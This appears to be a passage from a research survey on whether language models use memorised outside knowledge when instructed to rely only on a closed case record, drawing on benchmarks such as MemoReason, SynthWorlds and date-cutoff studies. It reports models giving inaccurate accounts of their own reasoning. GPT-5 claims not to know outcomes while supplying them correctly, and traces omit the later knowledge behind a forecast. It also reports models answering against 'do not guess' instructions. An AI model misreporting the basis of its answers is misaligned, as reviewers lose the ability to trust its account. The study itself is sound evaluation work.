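Reasoning raised over-answering in ten of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. The table gives averages over the four parts of the benchmark for four of the larger models.

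| Model | Over-answering without reasoning | Over-answering with reasoning | Strict accuracy without reasoning | Strict accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 56% | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30% | 54% | 54% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28% | 57% | 55% | 34% |

Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on had the best strict accuracy of all 39 tested. The 4B and 27B models in the same family both did much worse with reasoning than without it, so neither a model's size nor its family predicts the effect of reasoning. An operator would have to test the exact model in the exact mode they plan to use.

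Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps a model recall facts, which suggests that it should also increase leakage. This was true of the Qwen3 models, whose average leakage rose from 10% without reasoning to 15% with it. In the Qwen3.5 family, leakage fell from 9% to 7%, while over-answering rose from 35% to 47%. Those models answered more often when they reasoned, but the additional answers were mostly wrong.

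Leakage rose with model size in most families, although larger models abstained more in FaithEval. Llama-3.1 70B also over-answered less than the 8B version on PFaithBench (29% versus 49%). These findings are compatible because a larger model knows more, so it can give fewer unsupported answers while a higher proportion of them are true. A reviewer working from a closed record then has fewer errors to find, but a higher proportion of them are accurate statements that the reviewer has no reason to doubt.

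### Memory, guesses and inferences

Leakage, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is only an approximate measure of outside knowledge. Model families gave the true answer without the evidence on an average of 6% to 15% of the questions, and these answers made up 15% to 41% of their unsupported answers. Many of the other unsupported answers were presumably guesses or false memories.

The measure misses some leakage. In the counterfactual part of the benchmark, the grading model treats the altered answer as correct, so a model that falls back on the real-world answer is marked wrong and does not raise the leakage score. The measure probably also counts some answers that did not come from memory. If a question asks where a film's director was born, and the passage naming the director is missing, the birthplace may still be in the text and a model can pick it out by luck.

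A third difficulty is that a model may infer an answer the record does not contain, as Llama-3.3 70B did in one example. The altered text said that the singer Camila Cabello was born in Havana and was a native speaker of Catalan. Asked for her native language, the model noted that Catalan was unusual for someone born in Cuba but correctly followed the text and answered Catalan. When the sentence about Catalan was missing, it reasoned that she was born in Havana and that Cuba's official language is Spanish, so her native language was probably Spanish.

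Zhang and colleagues call this a typical leak, but that is debatable. The text gave the singer's birthplace, and Cuba's official language is common knowledge, so the model could have reached "Spanish" without remembering anything about the singer. The stronger objection is that the model presented a likely answer as if it were established, when its instructions were not to guess. A model could make the same mistake with the port if it read in a letter that there was a storm and added, from general knowledge, that ports usually close for about a week afterwards. No fact about this particular closure would have leaked, but the supplier would have won on a fact it never proved.

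*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) describes a way to isolate the effect of a model's memory. It uses texts that mention a possible answer without asserting it, for instance in a hypothetical statement, so the model should always abstain. Some of these texts match what the model learned in training, some contradict it, and some concern imaginary subjects that it can't have learned about. A model that relies only on the text should abstain equally often on all three kinds. If memory interferes, the model should abstain less often on texts that match its memory than on those about imaginary subjects, and more often on texts that contradict its memory.

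In the port example, the supplier's letter might contain the sentence "Had the port closed for 6 days, we would have sailed elsewhere." That sentence does not prove that the port closed at all. If a model abstains when the port is invented but reports a 6-day closure when the port is real, the figure came from memory, even though the number 6 appears in the file.

### Taking the evidence out of a case file

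Legal files are much longer than benchmark passages. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses files closer to real size, with a median of 115 items of evidence. The files come from official reports on aircraft, rail, ship and chemical accidents and on vehicle defects, and from incidents on a company's servers. The model sees a few items, requests others over as many as 15 turns, and then either closes the case with a stated cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. Bi, Wang and Ma withheld the official conclusions and anonymised identifiers, which makes it harder for a model to recognise an accident it has read about.

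Accuracy alone did not reliably show whether a model had used the evidence. US aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the collection mostly end without a determined cause, while cases from the other agencies mostly end with one. A rule based only on the agency, with no access to the evidence, scored 83 on a scale that averages success on cases that should close and on cases that should stay open. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 82 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79. Similarly, a model could often be right about late deliveries by knowing how such disputes usually end.

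The researchers therefore removed evidence to see whether the models would stop closing cases. GPT-6 Sol had earlier written a worked solution to each case with access to the official analysis, and the researchers removed every item those solutions cited. For comparison, they made a second version of each file by removing the same number of other items instead. The main figures cover 23 cases, none of them server incidents, in which the official report had determined a cause.

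| Model | Cases closed, other items removed | Cases closed, cited evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |

The comparison favours GPT-6 Sol, since the removed items were the ones it had identified as decisive. GPT-6 Sol also ran only once on each case, so its figures amount to 19 and 8 cases out of 23. Some closures may have been justified, because a large file can contain other sufficient evidence. But Gemini's closure rate hardly changed, and a general tendency to leave cases open does not explain GPT-6 Sol's reluctance, since it closed most of the files that were missing other items.

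Gemini also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. In one of them, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees, and investigators found a partial loss of engine power for unknown reasons. Gemini identified the power loss, wrote that nobody could determine its precise mechanical cause, and closed the case anyway. The written finding was accurate, so part of the error lies in the label, but in an award the label determines who pays.

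This does not prove that Gemini remembered the accidents. The removal test can show that a model's conclusions don't depend on the evidence, but not why. A model would keep closing cases after the evidence was removed whether it recalled the official report or closed cases out of habit.

### Fact-checking with the evidence withheld

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested models on 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In one condition, the models received the annotated evidence for each claim mixed with passages written for other claims. In a second, they received only the passages written for other claims. The models could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

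When the evidence was replaced with passages on related topics, Qwen 3.5 9B still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it had given with the evidence. The 27B version reached a verdict on 21 claims, 17 of them the same as before. Most of these verdicts agreed with the fact-checkers (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21). Pavlíček and colleagues decline to call the frequency of these verdicts an error rate, because some of the substitute passages may have had a bearing on the claims. The models may also have drawn on memory, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

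Requiring a quotation helped less than one might expect. In one procedure, two models proposed quoted findings, software checked that each quotation existed, and an auditing model judged what it showed. With the 9B model in every role, this procedure still issued verdicts on 38 claims. In one case, the auditor treated a real quotation about a prank website called React 365, from an unrelated news story, as refuting the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

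The 27B model's caution also led it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was sufficient. It gave that answer on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model and only 45 for the fact-checkers. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack, the sentence and the court but did not name the men, so the 27B model answered "not enough information", while the 9B model and the fact-checkers accepted the claim.

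On a strict reading of the instruction, the 27B model was right, because nothing in the passages tied those names to the crime. An arbitrator would probably ask whether anyone disputed the identification before treating it as unproven. An abstention counts against the party with the burden of proof, so a model that requires too much proof from the documents will rule against a party that had proved its case.

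## When the record agrees with what the model remembers

In the agreement variant of the late-delivery case, the port notice and the press reports both give 6 days, so the award is right and its citation is genuine whether the model relied on the notice or on the press reports. A reader can't tell which it used by reading the award or checking the notice.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes three ways a model might reply when asked which source it used. It may reread the document, judge whether the answer fits what it already knows, or use traces that remain from when it wrote the answer. Only the traces would reflect how it produced the answer. A model that rereads the notice will find 6 days there and name the notice, even if it originally answered from memory.

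Attribution software estimates how much each passage in the prompt contributed to an answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the supplied text overlaps with stored knowledge, and that all of them performed near chance at separating the two sources. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), however, finds that simple classifiers can identify the source of an answer from a model's activations even when text and memory agree. But such signals can be hard to interpret for a single answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for differences in how a model processes texts from its training data and new texts, notes that an average difference does not show whether any particular answer came from memory.

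Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers change the facts or choose the questions so that memory cannot help, then measure how much worse the models do.

### The same document with invented facts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) started with 100 short texts about famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles. They wrote 12 questions about each, 1,200 in all. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same kind.

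Each text has its own rules to keep the invented versions coherent. If the original reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. The researchers also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which can identify a person without a name, and searched Wikipedia and the web to confirm that the invented names did not already exist. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction.

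The questions fall into four classes. In the port case, an extractive question would ask how long the port was closed according to the notice. An arithmetic question would ask how many days late the ship was after subtracting the excused days, and a temporal question would ask how long after the reopening it arrived. An inference question would require some other kind of reasoning, such as working out whether the closure applied to the terminal where the ship was due. Each class includes questions whose answers change when the facts change, questions whose answers stay the same, and questions the text doesn't answer, which the model should refuse. The models were told to use only the document.

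All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points over all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the facts, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. One small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, had the largest loss, 15.7 points on inference questions. That figure is based on 100 questions, and its uncertainty range is about 6 to 25 points.

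Only three of the nine models clearly lost accuracy on questions whose answer stayed the same, and refusals showed no consistent pattern. The loss is thus concentrated in questions where the model must produce a new name or number. All nine models lost accuracy even when they only had to read a changed fact off the page, and the loss was significant in six.

Writing a reasoning trace did not remove the gap between real and invented questions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes one, beat a related model that does not by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions and by 12.6 points on invented ones, so its advantage was larger where the facts were familiar.

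### Why simple recall does not explain the loss

Tighidet and colleagues found that when models answered reasoning questions about invented versions incorrectly, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the real-world answer. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer, since they would then often give the real-world answer.

The invented names might have failed to trigger the memory, so the researchers repeated the test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%. This fits the earlier finding that recent models nearly always copy a stated fact even when it contradicts what they remember. If someone changed the notice from 6 days to 4 and a model got the award wrong, the wrong figure would probably not be 6.

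But the agreement variant contains no contradiction, so a model that abandons its memory when the notice gives 4 days may still rely on it when the notice gives the 6 it remembers. Memory would then raise the score on real documents without producing wrong answers on altered ones. The low rate rules out a model that ignores the document, but not one that uses memory as support.

Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Familiarity could help a model connect the documents. If the delivery receipt names the North Quay and the notice mentions only the port, a model that knows the port may treat the quay as part of it, although this is not in any document. With an invented port, it would have to treat the connection as unproven. The model would take the 6 days from the notice but rely on an intermediate step from outside the record. Familiarity could also help a model keep events in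 order, since it already knows the story. Or it could affect how the model checks its work, so that it accepts a calculation that ends in a familiar figure but rechecks, or needlessly corrects, one that ends in an unfamiliar figure.

If exposure in training fully explained the loss, the loss should be larger for documents full of very common names. The researchers counted how often the names occur in the searchable training text of OLMo-3-7B-Think and found no clear relationship between frequency and loss. However, all the subjects are famous, so a difference would be hard to detect.

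### Two parallel worlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two collections of more than 6,000 linked pages from the same 161,000 facts in Wikidata. One uses real names and the other uses invented ones. In the invented collection, Ryan Reynolds, born in Vancouver, becomes Derek Veylan, born in Metronis, and George Vancouver, for whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates in that collection move by 39 years. A language model wrote the invented pages first, because a model that sees the word "Austria" might add something it knows about Vienna. The researchers then put the real names back in. Finally, they told a model that each invented page described something real under a false name, and deleted every page whose subject it guessed.

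The difference in score between the worlds is the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is the score with real names and P_S is the score with invented ones. The table gives results for 1,200 questions that each need facts from several pages. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | GPT-5-mini, gap | Gemini-2.0-Flash, gap |
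|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Results of repeated searches while reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| All the necessary pages, among irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

The bottom row is closest to a short case file, and the models did slightly better there with invented names. Gu, Bhat and colleagues think that stored knowledge distracted the models from the pages. MemoReason found the opposite, but the advantage for invented names is small (within statistical uncertainty for GPT-5-mini) and comes from two 2025 models. The tasks also differ. SynthWorlds questions are chains of lookups, while MemoReason questions include calculation and inference, and familiarity may well help with some kinds of work and hinder others. Either effect is unwelcome in a closed record, because the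 quality of the decision would depend on whether the model had heard of the parties.

When the models had to search, real names gave a large advantage. Part of that advantage came from the search software, which itself relies on a language model. Its top five results included 56% of the necessary pages when the names were real and 45% when they were invented.

### Searching for what the model already believes

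Search matters for closed records because a drafting tool may query a file of three thousand documents instead of reading all of it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines search agents, which are models that issue queries and read the results over many steps. On BrowseComp, an established benchmark of hard-to-find facts, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions within four attempts without a search tool.

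The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. The average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without any search. They also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries drew this information from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

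*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as agents guessing from memory and searching for confirmation, and the query trace supports that interpretation well. The fall to 6.2% is harder to judge by the standard of a closed record, where an agent should drop a remembered answer that no document supports. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the agents correctly reported that they had found nothing or adopted a wrong answer from a misleading document.

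In the port case, a tool that remembers a long closure might search the file for "six-day closure", find the notice and stop. It would never read the harbour master's log, which shows ships unloading on the third day. The award would accurately cite a genuine document but leave out the buyer's best evidence. Memory can thus affect which parts of the record a model reads, and checking the cited passage would not reveal this.

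To test search without help from the models' memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the preceding 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions are probably not much harder in themselves, because human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. They will become easier for models whose training data includes those 90 days.

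### Are invented names simply harder?

A model could score lower on an invented document for reasons unrelated to memory. Models usually split unfamiliar names into several tokens because the strings are rare. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares single-token names with names split into several tokens. In Qwen3-4B, information relevant to the task was easier to read from the activations for single-token names. The difference was close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, so this problem may affect some models and barely affect others.

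*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, addresses the problem by comparing famous names with real but obscure ones. It notes that rare tokens alone disturb a model's activations, but its measure also separated these two groups almost perfectly, so familiarity has an effect of its own. The study measured activations, not how well the model reasons about the people named.

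MemoReason gives a partial answer for reasoning. In 400 questions whose answers never change, the researchers replaced only the names or only the numbers and dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when the numbers and dates changed, and odd names cannot explain that loss because the names stayed real. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed, which could be due to the odd names or to the loss of remembered facts. OLMo-3-7B-Think showed no clear loss in either condition.

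Invented names also tend to resemble each other. One MemoReason document has Velanthor and the Telvoran Conflict, and a SynthWorlds page has a writer who speaks Velthar and follows the religion Veltharion. In a text with dozens of such names, they may be harder to tell apart than Vienna and Salzburg, though neither study tested this.

Altered records can also contain odd combinations of facts. In SynthWorlds, moving every date by 39 years preserves the intervals but produces a writer who was born in 1974 and wins an award in 2043. Mixtures of real and invented facts seem at least as difficult for models as wholly invented ones. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of each document, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.7% to 91.9% at 80% replacement, then rose to 92.3% when everything was invented. That rise is too small to be certain, but hiding the names in a real file and leaving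 the dates alone creates a mixture of this kind.

### Sorting questions instead of inventing facts

Another approach leaves the documents unchanged and sorts the questions by whether a model could answer them from memory. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could do this directly because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose main training text, 97 million web documents, is public. They searched that text for answers to about 14,000 questions from two sets, and used a language model to check whether the passages they found answered the questions. About two-thirds of one set and 71% of the other had answers in the training text. A nanochat model could answer only about 1% of the remaining questions from memory, which suggests that the sorting worked.

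The researchers then supplied a passage containing the answer and had a language model grade the responses. Models with about 2 billion weights correctly answered 74% to 78% of the questions whose answers they had seen in training, and 68% to 74% of the others. So having seen the answer in training helped even when the passage contained it, and this test used no invented names.

However, the two groups contain different questions. An answer counted as seen only if its exact wording occurred in the training text, so long or unusual phrases, which are also harder to reproduce, were more likely to be in the unseen group. When the researchers accepted only exact matches, the gap grew from 4–6 points to 10–13, which suggests that wording accounts for part of it.

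The training text of most models is secret, so researchers have to rely on closed-book tests. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such tests to build a benchmark called DeR2, described in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. Doctoral students wrote problems from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025 and listed the concepts needed to solve each one. They kept a problem only if a model failed it three times without the concepts and solved it in one or two of three attempts with them. Each problem came with a set of papers, some relevant and some only on a similar topic, none of them containing the answer.

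Despite the filter, fourteen models later solved an average of 56% of the problems from the question alone. Some are stronger than the model used for filtering, and a model that fails three times may still succeed on another attempt. A strong model may also legitimately work out a theorem it has never seen. The average rose to 75% with the concepts and 63% with the relevant papers, but fell to 51% with the full set. Twelve of the fourteen did worse with the full set than with no documents. Ying and colleagues suggest that the papers made models abandon a workable line of reasoning without building a new one from the text. The researchers also cut the middle out of long texts, which may have removed evidence the models needed.

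A closed-book test on an award is therefore informative only about the model that took it, because a tool that cannot name the length of the closure today may be able to after an update.

| Benchmark | How it limits help from memory | Controls | What may still distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoReason | Invents names, dates and numbers within the same text | Rules for coherence; ten versions of each text; separate changes to names and values; several levels of randomness in the output | Rare or similar names |
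| SynthWorlds | Invents names and shifts dates | Names that match their type and change together; questions without documents; deletion of recognisable pages | Implausible dates; only two models |
| LiveBrowseComp | Uses facts less than 90 days old | Questions without search; a search for older sources of the same facts; comparison with human searchers | Newer training data |
| NanoKnow | Sorts questions by whether the answer was in training text | A search of the training text; questions without documents | Different questions in the two groups |
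| DeR2 | Keeps problems that a model failed without the concepts | Success with the concepts; a second round of tests by reviewers; papers that do not contain the answer | Stronger models; shortened texts |

None of these designs uses real but obscure names in whole documents, although doing so would avoid both rare spellings and implausible worlds. A test of a drafting tool could move the late delivery to a small port that the press never covered and leave the notice, the receipt and the contract otherwise unchanged. The tester would still have to ask the tool about the port first, because the tool may have learned in training that the port's river freezes every winter.

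## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest way to keep outside knowledge out of an award is an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only the documents" or "you know nothing after this date". It takes one sentence and can be used with any model, including those whose weights only the developer can access.

An instruction to ignore what a model knows is quite effective when a question asks for a fact outright, although the 6 days in the press reports remain in the weights. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on questions with the words "No facts are available" where the supporting facts would normally be. The models answered from memory under a permissive prompt and scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they scored 0.035 when the prompt limited them to the supplied facts.

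Zhang and colleagues used a similar instruction in PFaithBench, yet most of the models they tested over-answered. One likely reason is that "No facts are available" makes the missing evidence explicit, while in the silence variant of the late delivery the model must notice for itself that there is no port notice.

### Why researchers test with dates

To measure whether an instruction works, a researcher has to know exactly which facts it forbids. "Use only the documents" is partly ambiguous, because people disagree about how much general expertise a decision-maker may bring. A cutoff date removes that ambiguity. For example, a model told to answer as of May 2015 may describe Twitter but may not mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

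Dates also provide a comparison group, the events that happened after the model's training data ended. If the instruction worked perfectly, a model would predict the events it is told to ignore about as well as equally difficult events it has never heard of. Economists and investors care about this because they want to test forecasting methods on past events instead of waiting years for new ones.

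A date cutoff and a closed record both require the model not to use some facts it has learned. But a date cutoff allows everything the model learned about earlier periods, while a closed record excludes every outside fact about the matter, however old.

### Asking for the forbidden fact

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. They checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 2.5%. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. It was right for only 40% of quarters after its training data actually ended.

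That result depended on where the researchers put the instruction. They had put it only in the system message, which the operator writes before the user's first message. When they repeated it in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13. The 98.0% therefore shows how badly such an instruction can fail when it appears only in the system message, not that GPT-4o always ignores it.

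*ExAnte*, a benchmark by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), first checks that a model knows a fact and then asks about it with a cutoff date in the prompt. For an answer containing n claims, the leakage rate is

L = (1/n) Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ R_post]

R_post is the set of facts that nobody could have verified before the cutoff, and each claim cᵢ in that set adds 1 to the sum. For a question with a single answer, L is either 0 or 1.

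In one task, the models had to predict the share prices of large technology companies a year after the stated date. GPT-4o came within 3% of the real price 87% of the time when the prompt gave only the date, and 7% of the time when it also forbade using later information. But the added instruction also increased the average gap between its predictions and those of professional analysts from $72 to about $491, so GPT-4o avoided the remembered price largely by making poor predictions. In another task, the models were asked to list notable research papers published before a certain date. The explicit instruction hardly helped, and between 77% and 86% of the papers they named were published after that date.

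In a third task, the model is asked for the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a shipwreck, that happened after the cutoff. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this task on newer models in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. The table shows how often each model gave the correct date.

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
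| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% |

The one-day column probably overstates leakage. A model can tell from the question that the event happened, so even if it knew nothing else, it could guess a date close to "today" and often be right. Guessing cannot explain Gemini's 41% at 30 days, though.

Ding and colleagues also found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. An instruction before the question worked better than one after it.

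### When the forbidden fact is only a cause

The Covid-19 pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics from 2020 to 2021. Suppose we tell a model to use only information from before a cutoff in 2018, then ask it what year Tokyo will host the Games. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the postponement.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote 689 causal questions, in which a later event affects the answer but the question never mentions it. They also tested 675 direct questions, such as who is president, and 303 questions about words whose meaning has changed. On the direct and word-meaning questions, a cutoff counted as successful if the model switched from its usual answer to the earlier one. On average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1 405B, prompts succeeded on 82.5% of the direct questions, 70.0% of the word-meaning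 questions and 19.2% of the causal questions.

The difference makes sense given how a model stores facts. To answer a direct question, the model only has to compare a fact's date with the cutoff. To answer the Olympics question, it has to recognise that a pandemic after the cutoff postponed the Games to 2021, and that they would otherwise have followed the usual four-year cycle. The association between Tokyo and 2021 isn't labelled as a result of Covid-19, so a model can leave out the pandemic, as instructed, and still answer 2021.

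Something similar could happen in the late delivery case. A model told to use only the documents would probably not write that newspapers reported a 6-day closure, but remembering that figure could still lead it to believe a letter from the supplier claiming a long closure.

The 19.2% may be too pessimistic, because the scoring counts a failure when a model answers 2020 even without a cutoff and so has no other answer to switch from. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. With one of the same prompts, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of the causal questions, compared with 14% in the original study. Success rates were still 8 to 17 percentage points lower on causal questions than on direct ones, depending on the model.

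Forecasts are harder still to keep clean, because many remembered facts can bear on them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and told them to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. All the models had probably seen the outcomes of 201 questions in training, and none could have seen the other 276. The researchers used the Brier score,

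B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage and left 52%. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where events receive more press coverage.

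Even a model that obeyed perfectly might score worse on the second group, because those events fall at least two years after the stated cutoff and the others fall much closer to it. A smaller comparison avoids this problem. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek.

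The models' written reasoning rarely revealed this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning under the cutoff, more than 98% of the traces did not mention later events. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro started with an estimate of 10–20% based on past wars and lowered it to 4%. A careful forecaster could have made the same adjustment without knowing the outcome, so the trace is not enough to tell whether that knowledge influenced the model.

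Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining advantage on the questions they might remember (0.086, against 0.064 for other models). On Gao and colleagues' causal questions, by contrast, reasoning models did much better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 50%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed below 21%. This may be because the Olympics question can be answered with a rule that a model can reason its way to, the four-year cycle, while a ceasefire forecast has no such rule.

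### Different words, same answers

An instruction can also change how a model describes its answer without changing the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on dated US financial facts with several possible values each. The model had to choose a value and also select either "I already know the outcome" or "I do not know the outcome". When the prompt also told GPT-5 to answer as of a date before the outcome, it claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 27%.

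For example, GPT-5 stated that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct $55.51. Some correct answers may come from extrapolating a trend, but the researchers excluded cases where repeating the previous month's value would give the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy in the same test fell to 39% on facts too recent for it to have learned. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, claimed to know more often after the date instruction (46% instead of 37%), also with nearly unchanged accuracy.

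For a reviewer, a model's statement that it relied only on the record is therefore weak evidence. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make a stronger argument with a proof. Let θ be the weights of the real model and θₜ the weights the same training would have produced from information available by time t. The researcher wants the answer θₜ would give, but can only observe the answer θ gives when instructed to ignore later information. A correct answer may come from good forecasting or from memory, and a wrong one may come from setting memory aside or from imitating a less informed forecaster. Without further assumptions, the observed answer is compatible with any answer θₜ might have given.

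The proof applies to a single award. If the award gives the 2 days in the port notice, that alone doesn't establish that the instruction removed the influence of the 6. The proof does not rule out statistical evidence such as the comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, though that comparison also assumes that the models are otherwise similar.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) look for hidden influence by changing a detail that should not matter. They give a model a few economic statistics, forbid it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, tell it that today is May 15, 2005, and ask it to forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year later. A second prompt contains the same statistics but moves the date to 2030. A model that obeyed should make the same forecasts both times, because it would be using only the statistics and what it knew of the world up to May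 2002.

Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed. In one published answer, Kimi-K2 justified its forecast by the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s and arrived at 5.0%, exactly the rate in force on that day in 2006, though one match could be luck. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model might react to the year 2030 for reasons unrelated to memory, although the forecasts varied much less when they compared different future dates.

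### Better instructions

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to improve on a plain instruction. They attributed the passage to a narrator and asked for the narrator's opinion. In the late delivery example, the question would become "According to the port authority, how long was the port closed?", which is a question about a document rather than the world. They also added worked examples containing false facts. Both changes made the models of the time repeat remembered answers less often.

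*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) compares ten later phrasings, some of which tell the model to follow the text even if it is false or to treat it as a fictional world. Asking for a one-word answer added 4 to 12 points. Without that limit, Google's Gemma repeated a planted statement and then added that it was incorrect in reality. An award needs more than one word, and it can't treat every document as true because the parties' documents may contradict each other.

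Asai and colleagues had the model write a short sentence before answering. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. In Question-Recall, it lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often models chose the correct answer to the causal questions, a stricter measure than how often they switched answers.

| Model | Plain cutoff | "Let's think step by step" | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
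|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

The gains are substantial for such a small change, but the models still got 30–41% of the questions wrong. Asai and colleagues suspect that general step-by-step reasoning did worse because it brings up facts from after the cutoff.

They also asked Llama-3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. Success rose from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model deny every event would have scored 100%.

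For a closed record, the equivalent would be to have the model list its documents, then the relevant facts and the document each one comes from, before it writes any analysis. None of these studies tested that, but it would at least give a reviewer a list to check against the file.

### Newer models

The most recent models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026. In the conflict variant, telling them to ignore what they know may add little, because they already repeat a plainly stated fact from the record almost every time. The instruction matters more when the record doesn't give an answer or requires judgement.

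Direct leakage seems to be declining in some developers' models. With the cutoff 30 days before the event, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the forbidden date 94% of the time even with an explicit instruction, compared with 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the prompts were not identical. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked about as often as their predecessors had with the explicit instruction.

There is less reason to expect the hidden influence of a model's own knowledge to fall. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5, the most knowledgeable model they tested, was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Larger models remember more, and if their wording also followed instructions better, the remaining influence would be harder to see. This is an extrapolation, and a developer could train a model specifically to respect limits on what knowledge it uses.

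### Judges and jurors

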